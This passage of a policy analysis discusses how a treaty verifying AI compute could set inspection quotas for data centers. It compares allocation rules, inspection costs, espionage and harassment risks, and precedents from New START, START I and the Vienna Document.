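Counting a site against the host is the simplest option, because everyone can see where a building stands and inspectors need the host's permission to enter the country anyway. But a company could choose its host with the quota in mind. If State B's large site moved to a country that already had 59 others, its average would fall from 1.5 visits a year to 0.3. Moving to a country with only a few sites would raise the average, and moving to one outside the treaty would avoid routine inspections.

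Inspectors could visit the relocated site more often, but they would have fewer visits left for the host's other 59 sites. A frequency rule largely removes the incentive to move sites between treaty members, because a site of a given size gets the same number of visits in any of them. A national quota proportional to capacity removes only part of that incentive. At one visit per 10,000 H100-equivalents, moving the large site abroad would reduce State B's total from 34 visits to 14 and add the other 20 to the new host's quota.

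There is some evidence that companies move work across borders to avoid territorial rules. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*, Chinese engineers carried hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centers and trained models there on chips that the United States would not let China buy. But getting chips they could not have at home is a much stronger reason to move than avoiding a few inspections, so the case does not show that a quota alone would cause companies to relocate.

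Assigning each data center to its owner's country would stop a company from escaping its own country's quota by building abroad. It would also put most of the world's capacity under the American quota, so 18 visits would have to cover American companies' sites on several continents. Owners could avoid the rule through subsidiaries or joint ventures. Ownership could also be hard to assign. For example, the Emirati company G42 will build a planned campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies, according to Epoch AI's cluster data.

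Counting chips by owner would also miss rented chips. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. If each was as fast as an H100, the chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about eight days.

A rule could instead depend on who uses the computing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a bill before the US Congress that would bring some foreign remote access to American data centers under export controls and require cloud companies to check their customers more closely. It is harder to set visit numbers this way, because one site can serve many countries and its customers can change within a day. Cloud companies also rarely reveal who their customers are, according to the Institute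 for Progress.

The most workable arrangement is probably to count visits against the host state but require each declaration to name the owner and the largest users. The inspectorate could then group the sites that one company rents, even if they are in different countries.

### Minimums, proportional parts and blocs

A common minimum plus a proportional part would give both states some of what they want. Each state might accept 12 visits a year, enough for monthly visits to one large site, plus one more for every 20,000 H100-equivalents. Another compromise is to set visits at the square root of a state's capacity in thousands of H100-equivalents:

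| Rule | State A | State B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | 18 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Square root of capacity | 43 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 12 plus one per 20,000 H100-equivalents | 104 | 29 | 3.6 |
| One per 10,000 H100-equivalents | 185 | 34 | 5.4 |

Under the square-root rule, State A's coverage would be only 0.7, less than half of State B's, although the rule looks like a political compromise. The minimum-plus-proportional rule comes closer to equal coverage, with 1.7 for State A and 2.4 for State B. It also accounts for the risk that even a state with one large site could carry out a dangerous run.

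For real computing stocks, the rate would have to be much lower than one visit per 10,000 H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's customs shares apply to that total, the United States has about 12.3 million and China 1.7 million. At one visit per 10,000, the United States would receive more than 1,200 inspections a year. Keeping the American total at 180 would require one visit per 68,000, which would give China about 25.

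Quotas by bloc would help where many small hosts belong to one political union. The European Union has under 5 percent of global computing capacity, according to NDTV. But if each of its 27 members had a quota of 18, the bloc would accept up to 486 visits a year, compared with 18 for the United States. A single quota for the whole union would be much easier to defend.

Blocs would work badly in Southeast Asia. Alibaba Cloud operates six data centers in Malaysia, according to iG, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also invested there. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese operators expanding in Thailand and Indonesia. Putting Malaysia in an American or a Chinese bloc would assign some of its data centers to the wrong side, and Malaysia might refuse to join either. A bloc quota also weakens the national ceiling, since inspectors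 could make all of the bloc's visits in one member state.

Drafters could instead tie scheduled visits to capacity and have each state accept the same number of extra visits to sites the inspectors choose. With the 12-4-1 schedule and 18 extra visits each, State A would host 198 visits and State B 53, but neither government would have to accept more visits chosen by its rival than it could choose itself.

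## Harassment, espionage and the burden of visits

A host has most to fear from visits its rival chooses, because the rival could use them for something other than verification. Harassment means using lawful inspections to disrupt work, impose costs or gather unrelated secrets. It is hard to prove because it depends on the inspecting side's intent. Five visits to one data center in a year might be harassment or a sensible response to a broken seal. Drafters can limit the damage a visit does, even though they cannot control the motives behind it.

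Visits can interrupt work if chips have to stop while inspectors check them. They can also expose models and methods that have nothing to do with the treaty. And if inspectors keep returning to one company or one military-linked site, its owner bears a burden that its competitors avoid, even if each visit is harmless.

The cost of interruptions depends mainly on how much of a site has to stop. Each of State A's large sites has 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $6 billion at $30,000 per chip. If the chips last five years, idling them all for a day wastes about $3.3 million. The table assumes each visit takes two days.

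| Visits in a year | Cost if the whole site stops | Cost if 1 percent of its chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to one large site | $79 million | $0.8 million |
| 18 to one large site | $118 million | $1.2 million |
| 180 across State A, following the 12-4-1 schedule | $548 million | $5.5 million |

Replacing the 12-4-1 schedule with a quota of 18 would cut State A's bill by at least 78 percent. Letting inspectors stop only 1 percent of a site's chips would cut it by 99 percent. The second figure is optimistic for a site during a large training run, because the chips must stay synchronized and removing a few can halt the rest until the operator swaps in spares. Even so, State A would gain more from limiting how many chips inspectors can stop than from limiting how often they visit.

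### What each rule prevents

| Rule in State A | Most visits to the country per year | Most visits to one large site per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Quota of 18, with at most three per site | 18 | 3 |
| 12-4-1 as an exact schedule | 180 | 12 |
| 12-4-1 as a set of minimums | No limit | No limit |

Only the quota with a site limit keeps both total visits and visits to any one site low. An exact schedule stops inspectors from singling out a site but requires many more visits overall, and minimums alone give the host no protection.

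New START set an annual quota of eight Type Two inspections and allowed no more than two of them at the same facility, according to *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty.

A limit on visits per site gives less protection to a company with several sites. If one company owned all six of State A's large data centers, a limit of three visits per site would still allow all 18 visits to fall on that company. A limit per company would be hard to justify, because those six sites hold most of the country's capacity and inspectors have good reason to focus on them.

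A better test would be whether a company gets more visits than its size explains. Suppose a lottery chose the sites and a company had a 10 percent chance of receiving each of the 18 visits. It would get six or more in fewer than one year in a hundred. If inspectors chose the sites and the same company got six visits, it could reasonably ask them why.

### When reassurance makes a host less secure

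Access that reassures one government can make the other easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. Monitoring has to detect cheating often enough that the first state prefers to comply. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it learns by attacking or building up its own forces. The two states can reach an agreement based on inspections only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

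If the cost of attempting to cheat is small enough to ignore, their condition for compliance becomes:

τ ≥ λ × (G/S − 1) / (1 − λ)

Here τ is the chance of detecting an attempt in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with being caught and punished. S is the total value the two sides preserve by keeping the agreement. If G is three times S, the detection chance must be at least 22 percent when the chance of success is 10 percent, 50 percent when it is 20 percent, and 86 percent when it is 30 percent. A treaty with a low FLOP limit would need a detection chance near the top of this range, because a large data center can finish a forbidden run in hours.

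The other condition depends on what else inspectors might see. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for the host when civilian firms own the sites and the press already reports much of what happens there. They expect more risk at military sites, or where the technology being limited sits beside other secrets. Data centers could fall anywhere in this range, from one that serves only commercial customers to one that runs intelligence analysis in the next hall. Even a floor plan has military value, because it shows where the power and cooling come in.

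After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, almost always at Saddam Hussein's palaces or at sites belonging to the agency that protected him. Drawing on earlier research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

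A host that keeps inspectors out of one hall of a data center might similarly be hiding an intelligence contract rather than a forbidden training run. It might also be hiding weakness, as Britain was between the world wars when it resisted inspections partly to keep other countries from discovering how low its stocks of war material were. State B might want to hide that half the chips in a data center sat idle.

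Coe and Vaynman chose the three periods their cases come from, so the cases are better evidence that the trade-off can block an agreement than of how often it does. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, puts more weight on domestic and international politics as the main obstacle to nuclear verification. Coe and Vaynman answer this kind of objection by arguing that the trade-off is why domestic politics is so difficult, since each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. If they are right, better protection for secrets would make an AI treaty much easier to agree on, but if politics is the deeper problem, the hawks may find other reasons to object.

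### Daley's separation requirement

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this trade-off to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Monitors would need information about chips, networks and workloads, which could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work, and how a leading AI company organises its training.

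Daley therefore proposes a requirement he calls "filterability". The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He would not accept a mere promise that inspectors will ignore other secrets. A technical body would test how much information each method leaks, including when monitors use it repeatedly or combine the results with other data. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says whether this could work against a hostile state "remains conjecture".

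Counting chips probably comes closest to meeting the requirement, because inspectors need little more than serial numbers that the operator has already declared. Checking how the chips are wired together reveals more sensitive information, since competitors would like to know how a company builds its clusters. Checking what the chips compute is the hardest to filter, because inspectors need some evidence about the training.

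Daley also worries about a feedback loop. A host that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the host more fearful. The same could happen in negotiations over a quota, with one side asking for more visits because it saw too little on the last ones.

### Fewer visits or less access

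Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report that warned that more frequent and thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but put more American secrets at risk. The report considered frequency and thoroughness together, but a treaty can limit them separately. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access as separate variables when scoring arms-control treaties.

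The INF Treaty negotiations suggest that the depth of access matters more than the frequency of visits. The United States first proposed inspecting almost any missile-related facility at any time, then decided it could not accept this at its own sites. According to Coe and Vaynman, the talks succeeded after American negotiators narrowed the plan to one production facility. They also proposed a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Both governments accepted permanent inspectors at a factory gate, though they had rejected unlimited access.

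How often inspectors visit makes little difference to the risk of losing some secrets. A spy with access to the network could copy two terabytes of model weights over a ten-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. One visit a year with network access would put the weights at more risk than monthly visits without it. Inspectors also learn most of a cluster's layout the first time they walk through it.

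Other secrets leak gradually. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. Twelve snapshots of what a site was computing would reveal much more about its owner's plans than one, while twelve chip counts would show when the site had expanded, which the operator would probably have to declare anyway.

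A low quota could even lead to deeper access. The Union of Concerned Scientists described New START's inspections as fewer but more comprehensive than those under START I. An inspectorate with only 18 visits has good reason to ask for as much access as possible on each one. Monthly visits to check seals and serial numbers might expose less than one annual visit to inspect everything. The host would do better to accept frequent visits with narrow access, as long as inspectors could still search for hidden rooms.

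### Who inspects

How much a host needs a cap also depends on whom the inspectors work for. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements:

| Who carries out the verification | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials of another party | 95% | 53% |
| An institution | 5% | 47% |

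The multilateral 47 percent consists of 26 percent for bodies that the treaties created and 21 percent for outside organisations. Institutions carry out only 21 percent of all mechanisms, but they carry out 9 of the 13 that involve challenge inspections.

Miars and colleagues report that these figures came from a two-day research event in April 2026, whose participants ranged from arms-control professionals to graduate students. The figures count treaty provisions, not visits, and don't measure how well either arrangement worked. Two states making a treaty also have an obvious reason to use their own officials as inspectors, so past practice doesn't show which kind of inspector would be better for AI.

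If the United States and China inspected each other, the inspectors would work for the government with the strongest motive to harass the host. The host could retaliate with visits of its own, but that threat is weaker when one side has more to expose than the other. Each government would probably insist on a firm cap on visits to the whole country and another on visits to each site.

An international institution would have less to gain from disrupting one company, and its budget would limit how often it could try. Hosts might accept a minimum number of visits to each site with a maximum well above it, but they would probably still want a maximum. Governments set ceilings on routine inspections for nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons, even though both inspectorates are international.

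An institution also has to keep spies out. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied, but both sides would have to trust it. A host might not trust it, because spies penetrated the UN teams in Iraq.

Panda distinguishes the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear programs from verification between rival states. The main precedent for a quota, New START, limited visits by a rival's officials, while the main precedent for a frequency rule, the IAEA's size-based ceilings, limits visits by an international body. The two rules may therefore differ partly because of who was inspecting, not because one works better.

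Chennery and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors tend to get access to broader areas, while officials of another party tend to get more detailed access to particular items. A data center treaty would need both kinds of access, since inspectors have to search the building for undeclared chips and examine some of the declared ones closely. Drafters of a treaty between two rivals might have to negotiate harder for the right to search the building.

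### Managed access and other safeguards

Under managed access, the host may hide unrelated secrets as long as inspectors can still check what the treaty limits. Under New START, the host could cover the warheads on a missile before inspectors counted them. Inspectors could examine the covers first, and the host was not allowed to use covers that made the count harder. A data center operator could similarly cover screens and cables while leaving serial numbers visible. But if the treaty limited how operators connected their chips, inspectors would need to see the cables on some visits.

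Time limits reduce disruption, but they also limit what inspectors can find. New START gave inspectors 24 hours to finish a Type One inspection after counting warheads. At the rate Shavit assumed, four inspectors could examine only about 18 chips in one day at a data center. Drafters could allow more time for work that does not stop the chips, such as reading serial numbers or walking through the building.

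New START also required the host to stop moving relevant items off the site within an hour of the time set for naming it. An equivalent rule for data centers could bar operators from removing chips or deleting logs until the inspectors finish. It would not need to stop any legitimate computing.

If operators shipped sampled chips to a neutral place, as Shavit suggested, the inspecting side could study the hardware for weaknesses or tamper with it. A cautious host might scrap every returned chip. Scrapping monthly samples of 92 chips from State A would cost about $33 million a year.

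Agreed lists of inspectors can keep out some people the host distrusts. START I's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* let each side list up to 400 inspectors, all its own citizens. The host could object to an inspector only if that person faced criminal charges in the host country, had a criminal conviction, or had previously been expelled by the host. These narrow grounds made it hard for the host to delay inspections by rejecting every name. For permanent monitors at a site, the host could reject anyone it found unacceptable. This seems reasonable because someone who lives beside a factory has more chances to recruit sources.

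For data centers, the grounds should probably include commercial conflicts, such as recent work for a competing AI company. START I prohibited inspectors from doing business for personal profit in the host country, but an AI company would also worry about what inspectors did with its secrets after they went home.

A complaints procedure is harder to design, because the host could use it to obstruct inspections. Under START I, if the host believed that inspectors had abused their diplomatic privileges, the two governments had to consult. If they established that abuse had occurred, the inspecting side had to prevent it from happening again, but the two governments might never agree on what had happened. New START had a joint commission where either side could raise any question, and its work was confidential. Confidentiality made it easier for a government to admit a mistake, though a company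 with a complaint might never learn the outcome.

An AI treaty could let an independent panel suspend an inspector and have the inspectorate send a replacement. The visit should still go ahead, because otherwise a host could avoid inspections by complaining. New START guarded against a similar tactic. If inspectors cancelled a visit because of certain delays, or because the host interrupted it for safety reasons, it did not count against their annual allowance.

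### Refusal and abuse in practice

Refusals are easier to document than harassment. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* says that European and other states exchange military information and host inspections under the agreement, but a state does not have to accept more than three inspections a year. Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014) reported that on 19 March 2014, the day after Russia formally annexed Crimea, a Russian official said a forthcoming Ukrainian inspection would be the last that year because other states had used up the quota. Russia could then lawfully refuse further inspections for about nine months, when its neighbours had most reason to want them.

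Russia accepted a Swiss inspection in 2021, while its forces were building up near Ukraine. But in early 2022, shortly before the full-scale invasion, it announced that it would stop hosting inspections, citing COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). The quota had given Russia a lawful reason to refuse inspections in 2014, but in 2022 it refused without waiting for the quota to run out.

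There is less evidence of harassment. The abuse reported in Iraq was espionage through an international inspectorate, not excessive visits. TASS, a Russian state news agency, quoted a Russian diplomat who accused the West of using the Vienna Document as "an instrument of information war". Russia has a stake in the dispute, and the accusation concerns propaganda more than disruption. Most of these treaties also limited visits, so the lack of clear examples could mean that the limits worked, or that governments had little interest in harassing each other this way.

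Drafters should also expect hosts to give excuses for refusing visits that are hard to dismiss. The pandemic stopped New START inspections in 2020, when the danger of infection was real. Seals and power meters could cover a short interruption in visits to a data center. For a longer one, drafters could borrow the rule in MIRI's draft that operators must switch off chips the inspectorate cannot verify.
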